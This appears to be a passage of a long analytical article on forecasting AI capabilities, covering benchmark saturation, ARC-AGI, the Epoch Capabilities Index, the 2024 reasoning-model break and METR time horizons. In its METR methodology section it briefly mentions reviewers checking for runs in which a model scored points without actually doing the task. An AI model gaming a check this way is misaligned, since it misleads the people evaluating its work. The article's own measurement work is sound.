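|---|---|---|---|
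| 0 | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 75% | 3 | 75% |
| 2 | 100% | 9 | 90% |
| 3 | 125% | 27 | 96% |

The curve also flattens at the bottom, so going from 1% to 5% takes a larger gain in ability than going from 50% to 80%. Scores on a new benchmark can therefore stay near zero for a year and then rise quickly without any change in the pace of progress.

Log-odds forecasts assume that a perfect model would score 100%. If 10% of the answer key is wrong, the ceiling is about 90%, and after a rise from 50% to 75%, the next two scores would be forecast at 86% and 89%. The first two scores fit either ceiling perfectly, so we can't tell from them which ceiling is right.

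More data improves forecasts, but mostly after scores have begun to level off. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) fits straight lines and two kinds of S-curve to the record scores on major benchmarks, then chooses among them with a criterion that penalises extra parameters. Scores on all the benchmarks rose between 2020 and 2025, but passed 90% at different times. Each S-curve has four parameters, including the ceiling, which is a lot to estimate from a handful of record scores.

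### How many benchmarks saturate

The first large survey, *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva et al., 2022), predates ChatGPT. It covered 3,765 benchmarks in language processing and computer vision, only about half of which had results from three or more dates. A clustering algorithm sorted the 1,079 score histories from the 654 benchmarks with longer records into three shapes. About 43% of the histories grew steadily, 35% rose early and then flattened, and 22% stayed nearly flat before rising suddenly.

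Bursts were fairly common even before the current generation of models. But a flat line in this survey could mean that models had reached the ceiling, that the problem was hard, or that researchers had lost interest. Ott and colleagues classified the shapes of the trends after the fact, so their figures don't show how often a forecaster could have told them apart in time.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, used a stricter definition for 60 current text benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the highest that anyone can expect. Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, s₁ and s₅, with the standard error of that gap:

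saturation index = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / standard error

An index near 1 means the differences between the top five scores are within the noise. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 scored at least 0.7, which the researchers call high saturation, and 14 of those scored at least 0.9.

The count of 29 saturated benchmarks depends heavily on how the paper calculates the standard error. To stop huge benchmarks from dominating, it replaces the number of questions with its square root. If the best model scores 92% on 1,000 questions and the fifth-best scores 90%, the calculation treats the test as having about 32 questions, and the saturation index is 0.93. With all 1,000 questions, the index would be 0.09, which the paper classes as low saturation. When the paper used the full number of questions for every benchmark, only 18% stayed in the same category, although the ranking barely changed. The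 ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the claim that nearly half of benchmarks are saturated.

About 43% of the benchmarks released in the previous two years were already highly saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, but the difference was not statistically significant. Keeping the questions secret didn't seem to reduce saturation, though only four of the benchmarks were private. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, but this partly reflects how the index is calculated, because more questions mean a smaller standard error.

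The index also doesn't measure whether scores are high. Five models stuck at 20% would look saturated, but Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation. They warn that saturation and stagnation are often hard to tell apart, and that a stagnant benchmark can start to separate models again when a new type of model arrives. They named ARC-AGI as a benchmark that had stayed unsaturated for years. Within months of their study, the best models scored 98.5% on its original version.

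### ARC-AGI and its replacements

ARC-AGI-1, which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019, consists of puzzles in which the solver sees a few coloured grids before and after a change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. Language models made little progress for years, going from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024 (Chollet, quoted in Willison, 2024). OpenAI's o1 then reached 32%, according to Kowatek's *OpenAI’s o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning*, and a system built for the puzzles got 53.5% in a 2024 competition.

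In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power, according to *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* by ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the benchmark. ARC Prize released a harder version with the same format, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025, and ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games, a year later. The table gives the best score by a general-purpose model around each date. Most of the 2026 figures come from ARC Prize's *Results*.

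| Date | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2024 | 32% | | |
| December 2024 | 75.7%, or 87.5% at high cost | | |
| July 2025 | 67% | 16% | |
| December 2025 | 90.5% | 54% | |
| June–July 2026 | 98.5% | 92.5% | 30.2% |
| November 2026 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

The record for July 2025 leaves out the o3 preview, which OpenAI never released. The version of o3 released in April 2025 was different and scored about 53%. Projecting the rise from GPT-4o to the preview, even in log-odds, would have given a forecast of more than 99% by July, when the best available model scored 67%. A forecaster who returned to the old trend of five points in four years would have done far worse.

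Part of the preview's lead came from using more computing power to solve each puzzle (test-time compute). *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (Willison, 2024) gives a cost of $6,677 for 400 public puzzles in the cheaper mode, or about $17 each. If cost rose in proportion to computing power, the expensive mode cost about $2,900 a puzzle. A year later, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5%, only three points above the expensive mode, for about $12 a puzzle. A chart of record scores shows that small gain but not the more than hundredfold fall in cost.

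The jump on ARC-AGI did not carry over to the replacement test, ARC-AGI-2. Maginative's *OpenAI's o3 Sets New Record, Scoring 87.5% on ARC-AGI Benchmark* reports an early estimate that o3 might score under 30% on the new test. That estimate was too high, since no system scored above 5% in early 2025, according to IntuitionLabs. Scores rose sharply at the end of that year, when OpenAI went from 17.6% with GPT-5.1 to 52.9% with GPT-5.2. Extra software around a model also raised scores. In early December, ARC Prize listed the best commercial model alone at 37.6%, for $2.20 a task, and a system that had Gemini 3 Pro refine its own answers at 54%, for about $30 a task.

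Some of the gains may be specific to these puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's paper on the new test, reports that Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly used the benchmark's number-to-colour code when given puzzles as bare numbers, with no mention of ARC-AGI. ARC Prize concludes that developers had trained models on a lot of ARC-like material, intentionally or not. Keeping test questions secret offers little protection if a model has trained on millions of similar ones. Purpose-built systems also improved quickly. The winning score in ARC Prize's yearly contest on a private set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles was 24% according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), and 91.25% a year later according to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

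### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games that come without instructions. The player has to work out each game's rules and goal, and scores higher for using fewer moves. At the launch on 25 March 2026, ARC Prize (2026) reported scores of 0.26% for the best AI and 100% for people. GPT-5.6 reached 7.8% on 9 July, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% on 24 July. GPT-6 followed on 2 September, so we can test three forecasts that someone could have made in late July.

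| Forecast for 2 September | Score |
|---|---|
| Straight line through the launch and 24 July | 40% |
| Log-odds through the launch and 24 July | 70% |
| Log-odds through 9 July and 24 July | 97% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the same model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with another. The harness is the software that shows the model each game and passes back its moves. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. With the other, it also keeps its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The log-odds forecast from the longer period comes closest to 62.7%, and the one from the latest jump comes closest to 99.9%, so a forecaster who hadn't specified the harness could claim success with either forecast.

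The harness mattered about as much as several months of progress. Replacing the standard harness raised GPT-6 Astra's score at the highest reasoning setting from 62.7% to 98.6%. That is a gain of 3.7 in log-odds, compared with 6.5 for the whole rise from the launch to 62.7%. The higher-scoring run also cost less, about $17,000 instead of $26,000. Extra reasoning made a large difference with the standard harness, raising scores from 17.5% to 62.7%. It made very little with the other harness, since the model scored 96.7% even with reasoning turned off.

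Labs had noticed this before GPT-6. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described the effect of similar settings on GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Decoder, Chollet replied that general settings open to every customer were fair, but harnesses designed for the benchmark were not. That rule is reasonable for comparing products, but a trend line needs a stricter one, because a setting that becomes available partway through the trend will look like a jump in the models' ability.

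These results also show that log-odds stop being useful near the ceiling, where a few mistakes can change them a lot. With the second harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% at the "high" setting and 98.6% at "max". The gap is only 1.3 points but 2.7 in log-odds, more than the difference between 50% and 90%, though more thinking probably didn't make the model worse. On ARC-AGI-1, ten of the models that ARC Prize lists between June and November 2026 scored exactly 98.5%. The record there was flat for five months, while the record on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 8% in early July to 100%.

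### FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam

Scores on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of original research-level mathematics problems, made a similar jump in the same month as those on ARC-AGI-1. When the benchmark appeared in November 2024, no model had solved more than 2% of the problems. In December, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about 25%. When Epoch AI tested the released o3 in April 2025, the model solved about 10%. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a better harness or more computing power. It said the gap might also be due to the problems themselves, since OpenAI had used an earlier set of 180 and Epoch AI a later set of 290.

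GPT-5 reached about 25% in August 2025, so it took eight months for a released model to match the announced score. GPT-5.2 reached about 40% in December. Measured from the April test, the odds of solving a problem tripled in four months and doubled in the next four, which is fast but includes no single dramatic leap. The announcement predicted late-summer performance well but overstated what anyone could use at the time. Epoch AI has since added a harder tier of 50 problems and a collection of problems that mathematicians had not solved.

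Scores on Humanity's Last Exam jumped mainly because models were given tools. The exam, released in January 2025, has 2,500 expert-written questions from many academic fields. Models scored 13% or less until February, when OpenAI's deep research agent, which could search the web and run code, scored 26.6%. Five months later, xAI's Grok 4 scored 25.4% without tools, and a version that used tools and ran several copies at once scored 44.4%.

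A forecaster's choice between these two series matters a great deal. In November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.5% without tools and 45.8% with them. Over the same four months, the record without tools rose by 12 points, while the record with tools rose by 1.4. Someone plotting only the scores with tools might have seen a plateau while the underlying models were improving quickly.

The highest achievable score on the exam is also uncertain. In 2025 the research group FutureHouse estimated that 29% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology answers conflicted with published research. The organisers' own review estimated that about 18% of the questions in those fields were faulty. A scientist who answered every question correctly might therefore score between about 71% and 82% on that part of the exam. The organisers removed some bad questions before fixing the final set and later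 started a version that they can keep correcting. Those corrections may themselves raise scores.

### Linking many benchmarks into one scale

Since no single benchmark lasts long, researchers join them together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, assume that one number, C, describes a model's capability, and that each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness α:

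score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is the logistic function from above. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The steepness measures how quickly scores rise around that point. It is low when the benchmark's questions range widely in difficulty.

Models that have taken more than one test link those tests to a common scale. Suppose two tests both have a steepness of 1. On the easier test, model X scores 90% and model Y scores 50%, so X is 2.2 units more capable. X scores only 50% on the harder test, so that test is 2.2 units harder. If a new model Z scores 75% on the harder test, it is 1.1 units above X and 3.3 above Y, although Y and Z never took the same test. Measured capability can therefore keep rising after the easier test has saturated. But if X's developer had trained it specifically for the easier test, this method would overestimate the harder test's difficulty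 and Z's capability.

In practice, a computer fits all the numbers at once to match the known scores as closely as possible. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, each model having results on at least four. The fit used no release dates, yet the capability of the leading models rose in a nearly straight line, by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67).

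The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method with updated data and different units. The paper puts the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81 and GPT-5 at 2.65. If those are the models that Epoch AI set at 130 and 150, one unit on the paper's scale is about 24 index points, and the trend is about 13 index points a year.

Extending the line gives a capability of about 4.4 by October 2028. Ho and colleagues describe this as three more improvements as large as the one from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, and convert it to a METR time horizon of 17 weeks (interval: 2.6 to 30 weeks). These seem to be weeks of 168 hours, because their conversion formula gives roughly 1,900 hours at 4.4, which is about 48 working weeks. The conversion is uncertain because capability explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon for models METR has tested, and the forecast goes far beyond those models.

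The forecast also depends on which years the line covers. Ho and colleagues used data from 2023 onwards. When they added the sparse earlier data, the rate fell to 0.42 units a year and the forecast to about 3.8. In their one backtest, a line fitted to data up to September 2024 slightly underestimated the following year. They chose that date to make the test as hard as possible, because reasoning models appeared just afterwards and AI trends were changing. The small error is therefore encouraging, but it comes from a single test over one year.

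The index's biggest assumption is that a single number can describe a model. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involved images, while Google's models did well on the images. If developers all focus on coding, the index could rise faster or slower depending on how many coding benchmarks it includes. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight. Still, when the researchers dropped benchmarks at random, the yearly rate mostly stayed between 0.43 and 0.64.

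Another check tested whether labs inflate their results on the benchmarks they advertise. Models' results were 0.12 units higher on those benchmarks than on others, equal to two or three months of progress, but random splits of the benchmarks often produced a gap that large. Widespread gaming is therefore an unlikely explanation for years of growth. An error of two or three months matters more when measuring a single model's jump.

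The difficulty of the newest benchmarks is the hardest to estimate. When every model scores close to zero, the data barely constrain a benchmark's difficulty, and Ho and colleagues think their method tends to overestimate it. An overestimate would make the first model to do well look more capable than it is, until other models have taken the test.

### An audit of the evidence

Costa (2026) set out to forecast AI milestones but decided that the public data could not support the analysis. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* instead audits that data, covering 62 AI systems, 12 benchmark versions and 144 recorded events up to 12 August 2026. Costa wanted to relate training compute to time horizons, but only seven systems had public figures for both. Nineteen of the 27 closed systems had no compute estimate, and METR had not measured any of the 35 systems with downloadable weights.

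This gap is a serious problem when explaining why capability rises or predicting what a slowdown in computing power would do. It matters much less for the Rosetta Stone forecast, which extrapolates capability over time without using compute data. The forecast does rely on links between tests, and the audit is more informative about those.

Costa compared METR's old and new task sets using seven systems that METR had measured on both. Each doubling of the time horizon on the old set corresponded to 1.21 doublings on the new one, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. A ratio of 1.21 would by itself explain nearly all of the fall in METR's doubling time, from 109 days to 89, when it changed its tasks.

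Across six systems, a gain on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, corresponded to a gain on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, that was almost equal in log-odds (0.98 times as large) but 1.31 times as large in percentage points. This favours log-odds as the scale, though six systems are too few to settle it. Costa calculates that detecting a 10% distortion would take about 23 to 31 systems tested on both versions. Benchmark owners could make such comparisons possible by running a broad range of old models on every new version.

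Costa also found that 52 of the 71 substantive measurements, or 73%, came from METR. Because these measurements share tasks and methods, they could all be wrong in the same direction. But the figure probably overstates METR's dominance, since the audit includes horizons at both 50% and 80% success for 26 systems, which accounts for exactly 52 measurements. Counting each system once would reduce METR's share to 58%. Costa chose the 62 systems partly for the compute analysis and warns that they are not a census. The Rosetta Stone data include many more tests, but Epoch AI selected them all and ran some itself, so an error in its choices would affect both the paper and the index.

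## The break in AI trends in 2024, tested on later data

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models. These are language models that work through a problem in writing, often at length, before answering. Companies train them to do this largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and the training strengthens whatever led to success. The method works best when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming.

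These models make a good test of forecasting after a jump because we have two years of later scores, and companies kept releasing models of the older kind for some months, which allows a rough comparison. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (scores as of September 2026), o1-mini reached 136.6, which was 6.6 points above the record Claude 3.5 Sonnet set in June 2024. The record had risen only about 3 points a year since GPT-4 in March 2023. By AI Impacts' method, the jump was a discontinuity of two years' progress at the earlier rate.

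### Four chances to forecast the same record

The latest record in those data is 162.5 points, set by Claude Fable 5, which was released on 9 June 2026. The table shows what two of the three rules would have predicted for that day. The level-shift forecast adds 3 points a year to the newest score. The slope-change forecast uses the rate of increase from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1-mini in the first row, and from o1-mini to the newest model in the other rows.

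| Forecast made at the release of | Level shift | Slope change |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, September 2024 | 141.9 | 186.8 |
| o1, December 2024 | 147.1 | 176.5 |
| o3, April 2025 | 150.5 | 167.3 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 152.5 | 162.4 |

On the day of the jump, both rules gave forecasts that missed by more than 20 points, in opposite directions. A return to the old trend would have meant no new record until September 2026. Progress had sped up, but the jump implied a rate of 29 points a year, about twice the rate that followed. Eleven months later, extrapolating from the reasoning models alone gave a rate of 14.8 points a year and an almost perfect forecast. That accuracy is partly luck, because the margins of error on these scores are several points wide. Nobody had the index in 2024, so the table tests the rules, not any real forecaster.

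### Epoch AI's eight curves

In an April 2026 study, Epoch AI ran a more thorough test on four measures of capability: its own index, the logarithm of METR's time horizons, an index built from individual questions on several mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code.

The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a straight line. Another used two lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. A third was a line that could bend once, at whatever date best fitted the data. The other five curved upwards by different amounts. The steepest was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date.

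The researchers decided in advance to judge the backtest mainly by the error over the following six months, a compromise between forecasting usefully far ahead and having enough data to check. They also tested whether the winner depended on a few observations by repeating the comparison with one release, or one block of a tenth of the daily data, left out. They added a rival to the set of best performers if it came out ahead in at least 5% of these trials.

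Progress had clearly sped up on three of the four measures, and fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models did best across the three. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. In Epoch AI's updated fit to its index, reasoning models improve by 14 points a year and the others by 6. When o1-mini was released, the reasoning line was 4.7 points above the other line, equal to about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning models' rate.

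On WeirdML V2, a single straight line did best. Epoch AI suggests this may be because the benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that companies have not focused on in training. But the data covered only about a year before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a real change.

The two-line curve did well at forecasting progress after the break, but that doesn't mean anyone could have foreseen the break. Before September 2024 there were no reasoning models to fit a line to, and once they appeared, someone had to recognise that they belonged in a separate group.

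After the April study, GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5 set new records on the index, scoring 161.7 and 162.5 points. A line through the 11 earlier records set by reasoning models predicts 159.4 and 161.1 for their release dates, so the fast rate had continued. A single line through every record since GPT-4 predicts 160.2 for the second date, though it misses GPT-4's own score by almost nine points. Most records by then came from reasoning models, so even a line that ignored the break largely reflected their rate of progress. The choice of curve therefore mattered far less than it had in late 2024.

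Epoch AI's line reaches 170 points on 1 January 2027, with a 90% interval from 166 to 176. Epoch AI changed the statistical method behind the index on 4 November 2026, so anyone checking this forecast should compare the new scores with past scores recalculated using the same method.

### Where the trend bends

An earlier analysis, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, tested 5,000 possible dates for a bend in the trend across 17 record-setting models from December 2021 to December 2025. The best fit put the bend at 8 April 2024, before the first reasoning model, with the rate rising from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. A standard criterion that penalises extra parameters favoured the bent line over a straight one by about 13 to 1, and a stricter criterion favoured it by about 6 to 1.

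The date of the bend was much less certain. When the researchers resampled the data, the 90% interval for the date ran from March 2023 to August 2024, and the speed-up ranged from 1.3 to 3.1 times. The same method dated the bend in METR's time horizons to October 2024, with a speed-up of 40%. Amateur analysts on internet forums, fitting similar lines to METR's data, mostly got March or April 2024. When one analyst repeatedly dropped a random fifth of the models, half of the resulting dates fell between late February and early May 2024, but a few were as early as the start of 2023.

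The spring dates may be partly an artefact of the method, so they may be weaker evidence against reasoning models as the cause than they seem. Epoch AI required the two parts of the line to meet, so the line could bend but not jump. If scores jumped in September 2024, the steeper part would have to start months earlier to reach them. The two separate lines in the September 2026 update cross in early February 2024 when extended backwards, so a bent line could put the change in early 2024 even if nothing had happened until September.

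Still, something probably did change before o1. The best score by a non-reasoning model rose by 0.3 points between March 2023 and February 2024, then by 11 points over the next year, nearly as fast as the reasoning models. Epoch AI warns that its two categories are not cleanly separated, since companies began using more reinforcement learning, more computation per answer and written reasoning over the same few months. Some of these changes may have helped non-reasoning models too. Ho and colleagues also note that a real acceleration may be more gradual than a single breakpoint suggests.

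The measures could also share an error. In Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch, tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Many GPT-4-era models have horizons in this range, so progress through it could look like a speed-up. But their model also gives each AI an ability score that doesn't depend on converting difficulty into human time. After rescaling, these scores explain 99.6% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's horizons, so the flat stretch is unlikely to have created the faster trend.

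A harder objection is that the choice of benchmarks may exaggerate the acceleration. Many newer benchmarks test mathematics, programming and long chains of reasoning, which reasoning models do best, so adding them to a combined index could favour those models. The lack of a speed-up on WeirdML V2 fits this explanation, but it fits Epoch AI's account of narrower training equally well. Running old and new models on a fixed, varied set of tasks would help to distinguish the two explanations.

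### Why a good six-month forecast says little about three years

The separate lines did best overall, but on any one measure several of the upward-bending curves did almost as well. Epoch AI therefore says it can't pin down a precise growth rate. The curves are hard to tell apart because their predictions differ mostly for future dates.

If a straight line and a quadratic curve have the same height and slope where the data end, the gap between them grows with the square of time. A gap of half an index point after six months is too small to notice among scores with margins of error of several points, but it grows to 2 points after a year and 18 after three years, which is more than a year of progress at the current rate. A six-month test therefore can't rule out either curve, even though a longer forecast depends mostly on which one is chosen.

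In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) found the same problem with time horizons. Four curves, including one that levels off, fitted METR's data equally well. Moss calculated when the horizon would reach 125 years of human work. With a straight line on the logarithmic scale, the 95% interval ran from June 2031 to October 2033. With a quadratic, it ran from July 2028 to March 2032. The midpoints of the two intervals are more than two years apart, and neither interval includes the uncertainty about which curve is right.

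### The case for a plateau

As an alternative to a lasting speed-up, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) fits an S-curve to METR's results for 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. It estimates that growth began to slow on 6 June 2025. METR had also considered an S-curve, but found that growth would not start to slow until far in the future.

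Their S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, which means a typical error of about 5 minutes rather than 18. But both errors come from the 15 models the curves were fitted to, and the S-curve has three adjustable numbers where the exponential has two. Measuring errors in minutes also favours the S-curve. An error of 20% is half an hour for a model with a horizon of two and a half hours, and almost nothing for GPT-2, so the comparison depends mostly on the last few models. METR instead fitted the logarithm of the horizon, which gives every model's percentage error similar weight. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair.

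The S-curve also implies a ceiling that later results can test. A logistic curve starts to slow at half its maximum. METR's original estimates were about an hour and a half for o3 in April 2025 and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 that August, so the curve's maximum must be roughly three to four and a half hours. METR later put Claude Opus 4.6, released four days before the date on the paper, at about 12 hours. METR's new task set had raised GPT-5's estimate by 55%, but a ceiling raised by the same percentage would still be only about seven hours.

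*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), on Scott Alexander's blog, uses this failure to mock the common habit of predicting that a trend will level off just after the latest data. Its other examples are United Nations projections that falling birth rates would soon stabilise, and forecasts that yearly additions of solar power would stop growing. Every exponential must end eventually, but a forecaster can't work out when from that fact alone.

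Ge and colleagues' main proposal is more interesting than the single S-curve, and harder to dismiss. They treat a model's time horizon h as a product of its basic ability b and a boost from reasoning r:

h = γ₁ × b × (1 + γ₂ × r)

Basic ability (b) and reasoning ability (r) both follow S-curves over time, and r is zero for models that don't reason. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set the importance of each. In the fitted version, basic ability started to slow in November 2024, just after reasoning models arrived, and reasoning was projected to start slowing on 6 June 2026. Rapid gains in reasoning kept overall progress going while basic ability levelled off.

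This version had a mean squared error of 204. The same model with exponential growth in both parts had an error of 2,875, which Ge and colleagues take as a sign that S-curves are more plausible. That inference is weak because they fitted the two-part models to AI successes and failures on individual tasks, but compared the models' errors in minutes. If γ₂ is close to zero, the exponential version becomes METR's simple exponential, which had an error of 340. The exponential version could not have done so much worse than METR's model if the researchers had fitted both to minimise the same error.

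They also prove that a product of evenly spaced S-curves can keep growing until the last one levels off. In that simplified version, however, the growth rate only falls, because each S-curve adds less to it as it matures, so this version can't produce a speed-up like the one in 2024. In the fitted model, the speed-up has to come from switching on the reasoning term.

The two-part forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, so earlier results can't distinguish between the two. But the two-part model can never reach four times its June 2026 level. Its reasoning term was at half its maximum that month, so further progress in reasoning could at most double the horizon. Basic ability was past half its maximum, so it could add less than one more doubling. At the 89-day doubling time that METR has measured since 2024, horizons would pass the fourfold limit around the end of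 2026.

The Epoch Capabilities Index provides an indirect check. By 1 September, the record was still the one Claude Fable 5 set in June, 2.7 points below Epoch AI's trend. A slow period like this doesn't necessarily mean a plateau. The record rose only 0.3 points in the three months after GPT-5, then almost 5 points in about a month. By mid-November 2026, two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken the top places, according to Epoch AI.

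Ge and colleagues wanted to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own, and they call continued exponential growth plausible. The summer's results don't undermine that modest aim. *Position*, the version for the machine-learning conference ICML, has a much firmer subtitle, "AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially". Fifteen models and a fit to past data can't support such a definite claim, though the paper's call for more rigorous tests of AI forecasts is reasonable.

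### What the cause can and can't tell a forecaster

Epoch AI and Ge and colleagues largely agree about what caused the 2024 speed-up, but they disagree about what comes next. Epoch AI's trend line keeps rising, while the line from Ge and colleagues levels off because they expect a new technology to improve quickly at first and then slow down. In their view, exponential progress needs another breakthrough as large as reasoning. A forecaster who extends the trend is assuming that such breakthroughs will keep coming, or that reasoning can still improve a lot.

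Letting a model compute for longer can raise its score at once, but repeating the gain requires still more computation or a cheaper way to provide it. Reinforcement learning can keep improving models as long as companies have new tasks to train on and can spend more. If companies started by spending little on reinforcement learning, they could increase that spending very quickly until it made up most of the training budget. To estimate when these gains will slow, a forecaster would need spending figures that companies mostly keep private.

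The cause of the speed-up is more useful for predicting where progress will be fast. All three measures that sped up concentrate on programming or mathematics, where automatic checking makes reinforcement learning easier. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check. A forecast of progress in management or law based on the jump would therefore be much less certain than a forecast of mathematics scores.

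*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* recommends Lindy's law for forecasters who know nothing about the mechanism behind a trend. This rule of thumb says that a trend will probably last about as long again as it already has. In one version, a trend that has lasted T years has a T / (T + s) chance of lasting another s years. If AI's current trend began in 2019, this formula gives a 22% chance that it will end within two years.

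When OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, the faster rate was three months old, so the formula gives it a 20% chance of lasting another year. By September 2026 the rate was two years old, and the chance had risen to 67%. The rule is crude, but it assigns a suitably low chance to a new rate and raises it the longer the rate lasts.

Another approach is to ignore current trends and ask how hard a task is in principle. Ege Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that this works better for tasks AI can't yet do at all. As evidence, Erdil cites a 2016 list of important AI abilities by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, which left out programming, mathematics and even question answering. Extending the trends on that list would have missed most of what mattered by 2025.

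Erdil makes the same objection to economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would raise economic output by only about 0.7% over ten years. Acemoglu assumes that language models could affect 20% of work, that automating 23% of that work would be profitable, and that doing so would cut its costs by about 15%. Erdil considers this reasonable for better versions of existing language models, but expects AI to learn many tasks outside that 20%.

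Erdil's own estimate starts from the human brain, which shows that human-level ability is possible with a certain amount of computation and data. AI companies can already match those amounts for most tasks, so they lack only a good enough learning algorithm. Evolution found one using at most 10⁴⁵ operations, and people have used perhaps 10²⁶ to 10³⁰ in their search. If each tenfold increase from there to 10⁴⁵ is equally likely to bring success, a thousandfold increase by 2030 gives a 16% to 20% chance of finding one. Erdil halves the upper figure to 10% to allow for errors in the forecasting model, then argues that the true chance is significantly higher because people, unlike evolution, can make up for a worse algorithm by using more computation to train and run AI models.

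A forecaster using this reasoning in 2023 would have had reason not to treat a near-zero mathematics score as permanent, but could not have used it to predict the date of the 2024 break or the rate that followed. The assumption that every tenfold increase is equally promising is also a guess, and moving the upper limit would change the answer. Erdil accepts that extrapolation is often more reliable for tasks that AI can already do to some extent, and most benchmarks with a trend worth extending test such tasks. A 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030 also doesn't help a forecaster decide whether the index will be 166 or 176 in January 2027.

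## METR's time-horizon forecasts and what happened

The Epoch index wasn't available in 2024, so every test of it above is retrospective. METR's time horizons have been public since March 2025, and several people have since published forecasts of them for specific dates. By late 2026, some of those dates had arrived or nearly arrived.

### How METR measures a model

METR takes at least a week or two to produce the success curve behind one model's time horizon. It first runs the model on a small practice set to find the supporting software that suits it. The model then tries each task in the main set about six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it scored points without actually doing the task.

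Many of the tasks are similar, so METR sorts them into about 80 families and divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size. A family of sixteen tasks then counts as much as four unrelated tasks. To get a confidence interval, METR resamples the families, tasks and attempts many times and refits the curve each time.

The same curve gives horizons at other success rates. The 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon by a factor of 2^(1.39/β), where β is the steepness of the curve in the formula given earlier. For example, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of 12 hours but an 80% horizon of only about 70 minutes.

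METR has changed its tasks twice. The original set had 170 tasks, of which 14 would take a person eight hours or more. In January 2026 METR moved to a set of 228, with 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but it had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. No task was longer than 30 hours. When a model passes most of the longest tasks, there is little evidence of the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview, the last model on the old chart, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

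Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the third set on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, they estimated that the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

### Twenty months of doublings

In March 2025 the best model on METR's chart was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of about an hour, and horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR noted that they might have begun doubling every three to five months in 2024, but it had only six models to go on. The table extends each rate from one hour over the 20 months to November 2026.

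| Doubling time | Forecast for November 2026 | Miss, in doublings, against 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 7 hours | 1.9 too low |
| 5 months | 16 hours | 0.8 too low |
| 4 months | 32 hours | 0.2 too high |
| 3 months | 102 hours | 1.9 too high |

The forecast from the middle of the recent range of doubling times, three to five months, was very accurate, while the forecast from the long-run rate was too low by a factor of almost four. A forecaster would have been right to take the faster rate seriously in March 2025, but the range was so wide that the forecasts from its two ends differ by a factor of six.

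This is an imperfect test, because a horizon depends on the tasks used to measure it, and the 27-hour and one-hour figures come from different tasks. The November figures may reflect this difference. Starting from one hour in March 2025, a doubling time of 3.6 months would give 47 hours. Reaching 27 hours at that rate would require starting from about 35 minutes. The new tasks may be harder for their length, so that the models of early 2025 would have scored below an hour on them, or the trend line may not pass through those two points.

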